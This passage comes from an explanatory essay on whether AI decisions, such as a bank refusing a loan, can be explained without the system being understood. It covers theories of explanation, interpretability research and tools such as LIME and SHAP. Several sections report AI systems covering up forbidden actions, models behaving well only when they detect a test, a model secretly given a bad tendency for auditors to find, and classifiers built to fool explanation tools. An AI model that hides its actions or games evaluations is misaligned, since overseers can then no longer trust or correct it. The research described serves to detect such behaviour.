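The explainer's understanding raised the rating by about 1.8 points on average, and the recipient's by about 0.9. This surprised Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, because philosophers who connect explanation with understanding, including Wilkenfeld, had mostly emphasised the audience. The result is good evidence that people care whether an explainer understands, but it does not show that they think explaining without understanding is impossible. When only the chairman understood, the average rating was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, and individual answers varied widely.

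The participants were Americans recruited online, and they considered only one everyday story. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo say their data cannot settle how people ought to use the word. They also did not ask whether the vice-president should have kept quiet, which is the relevant question if explaining without understanding is improper.

### Whether it is improper

The best case that explaining without understanding is improper comes from Turri's *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*. He proposes that an explanation should express understanding, much as many philosophers think that an assertion should express knowledge. His evidence is the way people talk. After a fire, asking someone whether she understands how it started works as a request to explain it, just as asking an official whether she is authorised to make an exception works as a request to make one. The person asked about the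 fire can decline by saying that she doesn't understand it herself, but it would be odd for her to decline by saying that fires depress her.

Turri argues that understanding gives people the authority to explain, and that this hypothesis accounts for several patterns in conversation. Suppose a woman offers to explain why a fire started. A natural reply is, "Good, I'm glad someone here understands why it happened." A listener can challenge her by asking whether she really understands, or more aggressively by telling her that she doesn't. If someone accuses her of being in no position to explain the fire, she can defend herself by truthfully saying that she understands it. She would sound absurd if she said that she could explain the fire but didn't understand why it had started.

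The sentence stops sounding absurd when its two halves are about different things. The doctor can sensibly say that she doesn't understand how acetaminophen works but can explain why she prescribed it. A loan officer can say that she doesn't understand how the network calculates its scores but can explain what would have got the applicant approved. The patterns support a norm about the question the explainer is answering, which need not be about the inside of the network.

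Turri also derives his norm from three assumptions. People should assert only what they know. An explanation consists of assertions that answer questions such as why or how something happened. Understanding is knowing the answers to such questions. It follows that people who explain something should understand it.

Skow would reject the last assumption, because he thinks someone can know why something happened and still not understand it. If Skow is right, Turri's other two assumptions show only that explainers should know their answers are correct. But if Turri is right, understanding is easier than premise 3 suggests. In his example, someone who says that a short circuit caused the fire needs to know that it did. Turri does not require her to know how electricity heats a wire or why the wall burned.

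The argument for waiting fails because its premises use "understand" in different senses. Premise 3 is that developers don't know the algorithm their network uses. Turri's evidence supports premise 2 only as a requirement that explainers know the answer they give, and an analyst can meet that requirement without knowing the algorithm. If she has rerun the bank's network with a typical level of debt, she knows that the applicant's debt made the difference between approval and refusal, and she can say so without breaking Turri's norm.

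Turri acknowledges that the evidence does not show whether his norm is a strict condition or a strong tendency that allows exceptions. It also does not show whether an explainer who breaks the norm has done something impermissible or has simply explained less well. He sets aside ethical and legal objections to an explanation, which may matter most in the case of a bank.

Gaszczyk thinks that a norm for explaining should concern the audience instead of the speaker. On his account, people should explain something only if what they say puts the audience in a position to understand it. His main example is Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution at a university. She is an expert in the theory but believes it is false. She teaches it accurately because she thinks teachers should present the best scientific theory, and her students come to understand evolution. Gaszczyk concludes that her explanation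 is insincere but proper. If understanding something requires believing the truth about it, Stella gives her students an understanding she doesn't have.

Stella's case gives little support to the idea that someone can explain a network without understanding it. She doesn't believe the theory she teaches, but she knows it thoroughly and can answer questions about it, correct her students' mistakes and choose good examples. The clerk can do none of this. The teacher who reads a textbook aloud is more like the clerk, and Gaszczyk doubts that she is explaining at all. He also denies that telling a friend to watch a talk about evolution counts as explaining it, so a bank that sent the applicant a link to a dashboard of SHAP values would probably not have explained anything.

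Someone might defend Stella's sincerity by saying she really means "According to the theory of evolution, humans share an ancestor with the great apes." Gaszczyk replies that her students have no way of knowing this. If she added "according to the theory of evolution" to every sentence, it would distract her students and make them less willing to accept what she taught.

For the clerk, however, such a qualification is right. If he tells the applicant that her debt was the main reason for the refusal, he claims to know something he doesn't. He does know that the bank's software lists debt as the largest factor, and if he says that instead, the applicant can decide how much to trust it. The qualification makes the audience less confident, which is a drawback in a biology class but an advantage when nobody present can vouch for the numbers.

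A norm about the audience is not easy to satisfy. The clerk's figures hardly put the applicant in a position to understand her refusal, because she does not know what −17.5 means. The clerk therefore fails Gaszczyk's norm as well as Turri's. To satisfy Gaszczyk's, he would need to know about the network and also what the applicant already understands and how to build on it. Fleisher applies a similar standard to AI when he calls a system explainable if it comes with an explanation that puts people in a position to understand why it made a decision.

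### Whether mistakes go unnoticed

Even if explaining doesn't require understanding, an explainer who lacks it may be wrong without knowing it. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which neuroscientists saw this in people whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. These people often made up reasons for their own actions afterward. The reasons can sound sensible to everyone, including the person who gives them.

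Afroogh and colleagues warn that a separate model used to explain an AI system sometimes describes that system wrongly, and that people will not necessarily know when. Such models also tend to be less accurate for cases close to the line between two decisions. A bank hardly needs help to explain why it refused an applicant who scored far below its cutoff, but an applicant who just missed it is the most likely to ask why and the most likely to get a wrong explanation.

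The clerk could make such a mistake if the applicant asked whether a typical credit history would have got her the loan. He might add the 17.5 points back to her score and tell her no, although the network would have approved her. The tool calculated the 17.5 points correctly and the clerk reported them correctly, but they can't be used to work out what her score would have been with a different history. Anyone who had been told that SHAP values are averages would have avoided this mistake, even with no knowledge of the network.

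The doctor's position is safer because other people have done her checking for her. Clinical trials compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, so they can show that the drug doesn't work even if nobody knows why. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts likewise test and certify an AI system's outputs, instead of trying to explain its inner workings to users. This is an argument for using systems that nobody understands, but it doesn't show that anyone can explain them. Testing also works for some explanations, however. The clerk would have given the right answer if he had rerun the network with a typical history instead of doing a sum.

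Understanding a network and testing it are both ways to catch mistakes, but testing has limits. Rerunning the network can check a claim about what it would do, but not how it does it, because Networks A and B compute the same scores in different ways. Tests also have to cover the right cases. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million possible applicants, and an analyst who changes one feature at a time would miss a penalty that applies only when three problems occur together. An engineer who had found the unit responsible for the penalty would know which cases to test.

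Of the three readings, this one provides most of the support for the understanding requirement, but it justifies a weaker rule than the original. Explainers need some way to check whether their explanations are true. For a single decision, tests are often enough. The more an explanation says about the network's internal workings, or about cases unlike any the explainers have tried, the more they need to understand the network or rely on somebody who does.

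### Whether it has to be the developer

The first two premises concern whoever does the explaining, who in a bank is usually a loan officer, and don't mention developers. The conclusion follows only if officers can get their understanding solely from developers. But an outside researcher or auditor with access to the weights could also study the network, and might do it better than the team that trained it. Developers do have a practical advantage because they control access to the model and its training data. A bank that rents a network from another company may depend on that company entirely.

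The explainer also has to pass understanding on to someone else. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, have argued that understanding can't be handed over like information, because each person has to grasp for herself how the facts fit together. Gaszczyk replies that this varies with the subject. In an example borrowed from Stephen Grimm, someone arrives late and says "Traffic", and his colleagues immediately understand why. Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, takes more work to understand, though less for a physicist than for other people.

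Most explanations of a refused loan can be passed on by someone who doesn't understand the model. An engineer can tell a loan officer that the network takes off extra points when an applicant has both heavy debt and a short credit history, and the officer can tell the applicant. Neither the officer nor the applicant needs to see the network's weights. The officer only has to know that the engineer is a reliable source and repeat the explanation accurately.

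The recipient of an explanation can end up understanding more than the explainer. If the clerk reads out the debt on file and the applicant spots a typing error, she understands why the network scored her so low, although neither the clerk nor the network's developers did. If the bank had told her nothing until its developers understood the network, the error would have stayed in her file.

### Whether understanding would be enough

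Dhurandhar thinks that even if developers completely understood a deep network, they would have finished only his first stage. The harder stage would remain, he thinks, because researchers have no objective way to describe what is in a user's mind. A full map of the causes inside a model might be too large to take in, and its parts might not correspond to anything that people have words for. Similarly, Fleisher thinks that if researchers learned which feature of the world each unit in a deep network tracks, many of those features would probably still look arbitrary to people.

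Technical knowledge can even make it harder to explain a model to laypeople. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers followed a written policy to explain a medical AI system to the people it affected. None of their explanations fully complied. The researchers judged that 88% would probably make no sense to anyone without machine learning expertise, and many resembled internal documents for colleagues. Almost half of the explanations of individual results included images with highlighted areas without saying what the highlighting meant. Of the explanations of individual results intended for patients, 22% relied on unexplained medical terms such as "microaneurysms".

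The researchers judged for themselves what patients could follow, rather than testing it with patients. The experiment also doesn't show how developers would do if they fully understood the network. But unexplained jargon and unlabelled pictures come from not thinking about the reader, and knowing more about the network would not have prevented them.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that better writing would not solve the problem. An explanation faithful to a deep network will overwhelm users with its complexity, and one simple enough for them to follow will omit or distort so much that it gives them a false sense of understanding. If this is right, developers could understand a network perfectly and still be unable to give users an explanation that is both true and useful.

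Yampolskiy reaches the same conclusion with the example of a mortgage lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and every weight would be useless as an explanation, but naming only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the network might have decided differently without them.

Yampolskiy supports this with an argument about data compression. There are eight possible strings of three binary digits but only four of two digits, so no code can shorten all eight to two digits and still tell them apart. In general, no method can shorten every message without losing information. He treats an explanation as a compressed version of the model and data behind a decision, and infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both shorter and complete. The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that some messages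 can't be shortened, not that the bank's decisions are among them, and an explanation only has to preserve enough of the model to answer the recipient's question.

A counterfactual can be a simple but completely true statement about a complicated network. Yampolskiy's lender could tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a typical amount of debt and everything else in her file unchanged. This statement accounts for the other 98 facts by holding them fixed, and the lender can check it by running the network once. The applicant learns very little about the network, but she would be misled only if she took the statement for a full account of how the lender decides.

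Yampolskiy's own discussion of children also suggests that accuracy and simplicity conflict less sharply than he claims. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from might hear that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join inside the mother, or that a stork brings them. Both answers are simple and leave out DNA, but the stork story is a lie. A child who hears about the seed and the egg can add details later without having to unlearn that answer.

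Teachers sometimes say things that are strictly false. Gaszczyk describes Bill, a primary school teacher who tells his pupils that humans descended from apes. Bill knows that humans and the other great apes share a common ancestor, but thinks the simpler version will help his pupils more. Another teacher, Monica, tells her pupils that electrons circle the nucleus of an atom, as in Niels Bohr's model, although she knows this is wrong. Gaszczyk counts both explanations as proper because the pupils gain some real understanding. He cites classroom research by McKagan and colleagues, who found that learning Bohr's model first may help students understand more accurate models later.

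Some falsehoods are still unacceptable on this view. Saying that humans descended from frogs would be as simple as Bill's version but much less helpful, because pupils would be worse at predicting which animals are closely related to us. Creationism fails altogether because it isn't based on the facts at all.

Philosophers disagree about how far this tolerance should go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding a subject from understanding why something happened. Many philosophers accept that people can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about it. Catherine Elgin, who introduced the example about apes, allows even central beliefs to be false. She points out that Copernicus improved people's understanding of the planets although he wrongly thought the Earth's orbit was a circle. Most philosophers are stricter about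 understanding why something happened. A man who thinks an arsonist burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down.

Like the man with the burned house, a refused applicant asks why one thing happened, so she needs a true answer, even if it is short. A bank describing to the public how its network generally works is more like Bill, and can give an approximate account.

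Bill's case also gives some support to the understanding requirement. He can tell that "descended from apes" is close enough to the truth because he knows the fuller theory, and he can correct a pupil who concludes that her great-great-grandmother was a chimpanzee. LIME leaves out features because a formula penalises long explanations, whether or not anyone has considered what the omission will lead a particular applicant to believe. For a single decision, the bank can compensate by changing the omitted features and rerunning the network. But developers who simplify an account of the algorithm itself must know the algorithm to tell which parts they can safely leave out.

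## How far developers understand deep networks

Researchers have worked out the algorithms of a few very small networks in nearly every detail. For these networks, premise 3 of the argument for waiting, that developers do not understand how deep networks reach their outputs, is false. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are much harder to understand.

### A network that adds like a clock

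If it is nine o'clock now, in five hours it will be two o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums as examples. The network first memorised these and failed on the others. Much later in training, it quite suddenly began to get the others right too, so it must have learned a method.

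The method turned out to be trigonometry. The network represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far the hand moves at each step. It then combines the values for a and b as in the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

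sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The right answer therefore gets the highest score. Totals above 113 need no special treatment because a full turn brings the hand back to where it was.

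On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The first two formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 then scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on the dial, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network Nanda and colleagues examined uses five clocks running at different speeds and adds up the scores, so a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one clock loses ground on the others.

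As with networks A and B in the loan example, Nanda and colleagues could not tell from the network's right answers which method it used, so they had to examine its internal workings. The weights that represent the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. A weighted sum of the cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The network failed when the researchers removed the five key frequencies, but did slightly better than before when they removed everything else. They could also explain the sudden improvement. The trigonometric method had been developing gradually for a long time while the network still depended on its memorised answers, which training later removed.

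This is about as well as anyone has understood a trained network, but the result may not apply even to similar networks. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on modular addition for *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and found that small design changes could lead a network to learn a different algorithm, so researchers have to examine each network separately. Modular addition is also unusually easy to study, because mathematicians already knew the identities that researchers found in the weights.

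### Features inside language models

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. No formula gives the right next word, so researchers can't look for a known piece of mathematics in the model. They look for features and circuits instead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as an interpretable property that the network encodes in its activity, as opposed to an input such as an applicant's debt. A circuit is a group of connected features.

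Researchers found some circuits fairly early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, mentions work from 2022 on induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern. They are a kind of attention head, a part of the model that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a story has mentioned Mrs Dalloway, and the latest word is again "Mrs". One head has already marked every word with the word before it. The induction head then finds the word marked "Mrs", which is "Dalloway", and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

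In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei recalls that researchers at Anthropic, the company he runs, could immediately interpret a few individual neurons, but that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents each concept by a combination of neurons and can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons.

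*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons have only three pairs, so this saves nothing, but 100 neurons have 4,950. The scheme works only when few concepts are present at once. If a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons are active, and their activity doesn't show whether the text also mentions bread.

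To separate the concepts, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. If x is the list of activity levels at one point in the language model, the autoencoder computes

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + d

where f is a much longer list, with one number for each candidate feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from that list. Training adjusts W, b, D and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

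The first part of the autoencoder's training loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so the autoencoder learns to represent the activity at each moment with only a few features. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common, or have another AI model do it. According to Amodei, the features Anthropic found this way included one for music that expresses discontent.

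Labels like this are guesses about what a feature does, and one way to test them is to change the feature's activity and watch the output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says about the bridge, but it doesn't show that the feature represents only the bridge.

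By 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. Barez and colleagues discuss features that never activate, features that duplicate one another, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder that finds them from a different random start. These changes show that the features depend partly on the autoencoder, not only on the model. A feature that seems to mean "God" may also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

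### Tracing how Claude names a capital

Explaining a model's algorithm requires knowing how its features work together, as well as what they are. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues described a method for working this out in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling to the public.

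They begin by training a replacement for the model's neurons, made of features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they run the original model and record where its attention heads look. They fix the replacement's attention to match, and add a correction wherever its activity differs from the original's. On this prompt the replacement now gives exactly the original's output. Because attention is fixed and features have taken the place of neurons, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

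effect of s on t = aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph, a network of arrows from the words of the prompt to the output. Then they delete the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly derived the answer through Texas and partly relied on a direct association. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the activity for Texas and substituted activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

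Researchers used the same method to show that Claude planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, features for a possible last word, "rabbit", were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could not have learned this about the algorithm from the finished poem, which looks the same whether the model chose the rhyme at the start of the line or at the end.

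Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, on prompts they had picked, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much of the model anyone understands. They presented successful cases in the paper and said that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The method's largest omission is attention. A graph takes as given which words each attention head draws on, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model took it from there. For an induction head, this would leave out the most interesting step, the search for the earlier "Mrs". Another gap is that nobody knows what the corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's represent. Without them, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next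 token as the original only about half the time. Graphs also leave out inactive features, so they can miss cases where a model did not refuse a request because something switched a refusal feature off.

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it is a local explanation, even though it describes the inside of the model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and Anthropic was trying to automate the search for them.

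### The dispute about neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) that much of this effort was a detour. He says the field gave up on neurons too early because it misread its own examples. The most famous was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face.

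Cammarata studied how neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he counted the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activity separately. He estimated that about 90% of these directions have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

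In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions to his essay, points out that this figure is not comparable with the later 90% because it comes from a different model, GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. That is a fairer comparison, although his tools and his standard for one meaning had changed too. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose, and some of the examples still look like mixtures to him.

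In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model from the same family. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests researchers can concentrate on the strong activations, although an average can hide serious damage to a rare skill.

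AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This was an easy test, because anyone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a random one. A harder test replaced the neuron with a word-by-word simulation of its strong activations. The simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, meaning the most damage that such a test could undo.

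These results make it hard to argue that language models are unreadable jumbles. But most of the algorithm is still unknown, because a neuron's effect depends on which other neurons are active. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Accurate descriptions of each neuron alone would not reveal this.

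### The turn away from complete explanation

Barez and colleagues say that methods for understanding models have lagged behind the models' abilities. They call this difference the interpretability gap and warn that it may widen as models grow. A year earlier, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had observed that the field's main goal was to reverse-engineer whole networks, but that most research dealt with parts of the task.

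Two leading research teams have since changed their plans. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. Anthropic's team had for years aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe fully how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

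Part of Lindsey's explanation is that safety work can't wait. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only what a model writes may miss more. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team has had more success with tools that turn internal activity into text. It already uses them for monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

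Lindsey's team still does basic research, and both teams use methods that came out of the earlier work, so these changes are not an admission that the older research failed. But the researchers best placed to produce a complete explanation of a large model no longer expect to have one soon enough to rely on it.

### Whether partial knowledge is enough

Amodei argued in 2025 that developers' ignorance is dangerous. He reasoned that because nobody designed a model's mechanisms, nobody can predict from them whether it will do something harmful that its developers never intended. Developers can test its behaviour, but tests are least reliable for deception, the problem that worried him most, because a deceptive model might behave well in them. He compared testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted something like an MRI scan that could find such problems by examining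 a model's internals, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work.

He called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. *The Beauty of Something Grown* offers steam engines as a counterexample. People used them long before anyone understood the physics, and the effort to understand them led to thermodynamics. The comparison is historically fair but gives limited comfort, because a deep network might behave well only while it is being tested, a concern that didn't arise with steam engines.

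Amodei also wrote that AI's opacity legally prevents its use in decisions that must be explainable, such as mortgage assessments. This overstates what a lender has to know, since the lender can often find and check the reasons for a refusal by rerunning the network.

The pragmatic researchers agree with Amodei that looking inside models is useful, but they do not think it has to produce a complete account. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change at DeepMind, Nanda gives the example of Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, so it may have been behaving well for that reason. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They learned something important about the test results without knowing the algorithm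 Claude uses to recognise a test.

Amodei's own evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had one team secretly give a model a bad tendency and asked other teams to find out what was wrong with it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, though none had anything close to a full account of the model.

In both cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for, or at least that there was something to find. Showing that a model contains no dangerous tendency at all is much harder. Nanda's neurons for pointed objects and socks are a problem for that task, because the dangerous combination could be among the parts nobody has examined. Partial knowledge can be enough to find a fault, investigate an incident or test a particular repair, but it can't give Amodei the assurance he wants. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding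 among the field's risks.

Amodei did not demand complete knowledge either. He wrote that every advance makes problems easier to find, and Anthropic's stated goal was to detect most of them reliably by 2027. With 2027 weeks away, Lindsey's update suggests that the company has not yet reached that goal.

### What developers know about which models

Of the four kinds of understanding described earlier, developers of large language models have one in full and parts of the others.

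| Kind of understanding | Modular addition network | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| How developers built and trained it | Complete | Complete in outline, mostly inside the company |
| What it will do | Complete, since there are only 12,769 sums | Broad trends, and whatever tests have covered |
| Which algorithm it uses | Nearly complete | Fragments, for some behaviours and prompts |
| Why the algorithm works | Complete, from trigonometry | Known for a few of those fragments |

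Developers can always find out what a model does with a given prompt by running it, but they are less able to predict its behavior than this may suggest. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that their predictions rely on known regularities, for instance that more computing power tends to improve performance and that a model retrained on new data forgets some of what it had learned. These regularities hold mainly in settings close to those where people observed them, unlike the law of gravity, which covers both a falling stone and the Moon.

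Premise 3 is therefore true of large language models if "understand" means knowing the algorithm behind most outputs, but the premise is too strong if it means that developers know nothing about what happens inside the models. Outside researchers can also supply this knowledge. Tigges and colleagues, for example, work at Goodfire, which did not train the Qwen model whose neurons they described.

The bank's loan network lies somewhere between the two columns of the table. With twenty inputs and perhaps a few thousand weights, it would be tiny compared with any chatbot, and an engineer might well be able to find the unit that subtracts the extra 15 points. Success isn't guaranteed, because borrowers don't follow a neat formula as clock arithmetic does. Most of the research described here concerns language and image models, and few people have reason to spend weeks studying one bank's network,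 so if its developers say that nobody understands it, they may mean only that nobody has tried.

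## Explanations made by analysis tools

An analyst who doesn't understand a bank's neural network can still run LIME or SHAP on a refused loan application and get a list of reasons for the refusal. The software doesn't understand the network either. If the list is a good explanation, then developers don't have to understand a model before it can be explained. Researchers have tested how good these explanations are and whether the people who use them can judge their quality.

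### Whether a surrogate has to be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If a readable surrogate computed exactly what the bank's network computes, the bank could replace the network with the surrogate. So as long as the bank has a reason to keep the network, the surrogate must sometimes differ from it. Afroogh and colleagues based their dilemma about faithfulness on the same idea.

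Rudin imagines a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. She concludes that if nobody can tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong, nobody can trust its explanations or the black box itself.

But the bank can at least tell when the surrogate's decision differs from the original model's, because it has both models and can run them on the same application before it writes to the applicant. A surrogate that is right about nine applicants in ten, with a warning about the tenth, may be good enough for a stated purpose, such as sorting thousands of refusals into rough groups for an engineer to examine. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek reject the idea that there is one true explanation that every method should approximate. They would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its users.

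Rudin's better objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores from COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Comparing outputs would not reveal this kind of mistake. To avoid it, an analyst has to know that a surrogate describes a pattern in the outputs, which other features may have produced. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

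Rudin recommends using interpretable models for important decisions. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Her advice suits the bank, whose data also consist of a few meaningful features, but it helps less with chatbots. The 2026 paper *Position*, which she co-wrote, still recommends interpretable models where they are feasible. It acknowledges that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, and that post-hoc methods are therefore often the only tools available.

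### Pictures that ignore the network

A saliency map is an image that highlights the pixels a method counts as important to a network's output. If the map explains what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests.

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculated the map at each stage. They did this with a large network that recognises objects in photographs and with smaller ones that recognise handwritten digits or clothes. In the other test, they shuffled the labels before training, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess the labels of new pictures. They then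 compared the maps from these networks with those from normally trained networks.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

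Other results were harder to judge by eye. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the original picture shows through whatever the network does. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the map had changed in which pixels it marked as counting for or against the answer. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks outlines in a picture without using a network. A doctor might likewise find a map of an X-ray convincing because it shows the outline of a lung, even though that outline could come from the X-ray itself rather than from anything the network does.

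*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that results of the original test depend on the pictures researchers use. It describes tests with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted that object and passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks, but an analyst needs evidence from a similar task before relying on it.

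Researchers have since extended the tests to other kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier changed a great deal when its weights were randomised, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. This conclusion is too strong, because a map can react to a network's weights and still be wrong about what the network does.

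Even a saliency map that correctly shows which parts of an image a network uses may explain very little. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither can explain why the network preferred one answer to the other. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

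### Models built to look harmless

A company could also mislead these tools on purpose. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, and many of these copies combine values that would hardly ever occur together in real life. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presents classifiers built to recognise such copies and treat them differently from real cases, much as some carmakers' software recognised emissions tests.

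They used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Their underlying classifiers decided real cases by race alone or, for the loans, by sex alone. The disguised versions used a harmless feature instead when given altered copies of the cases. The table shows how often this disguise removed race or sex from first place in the explanation.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
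|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

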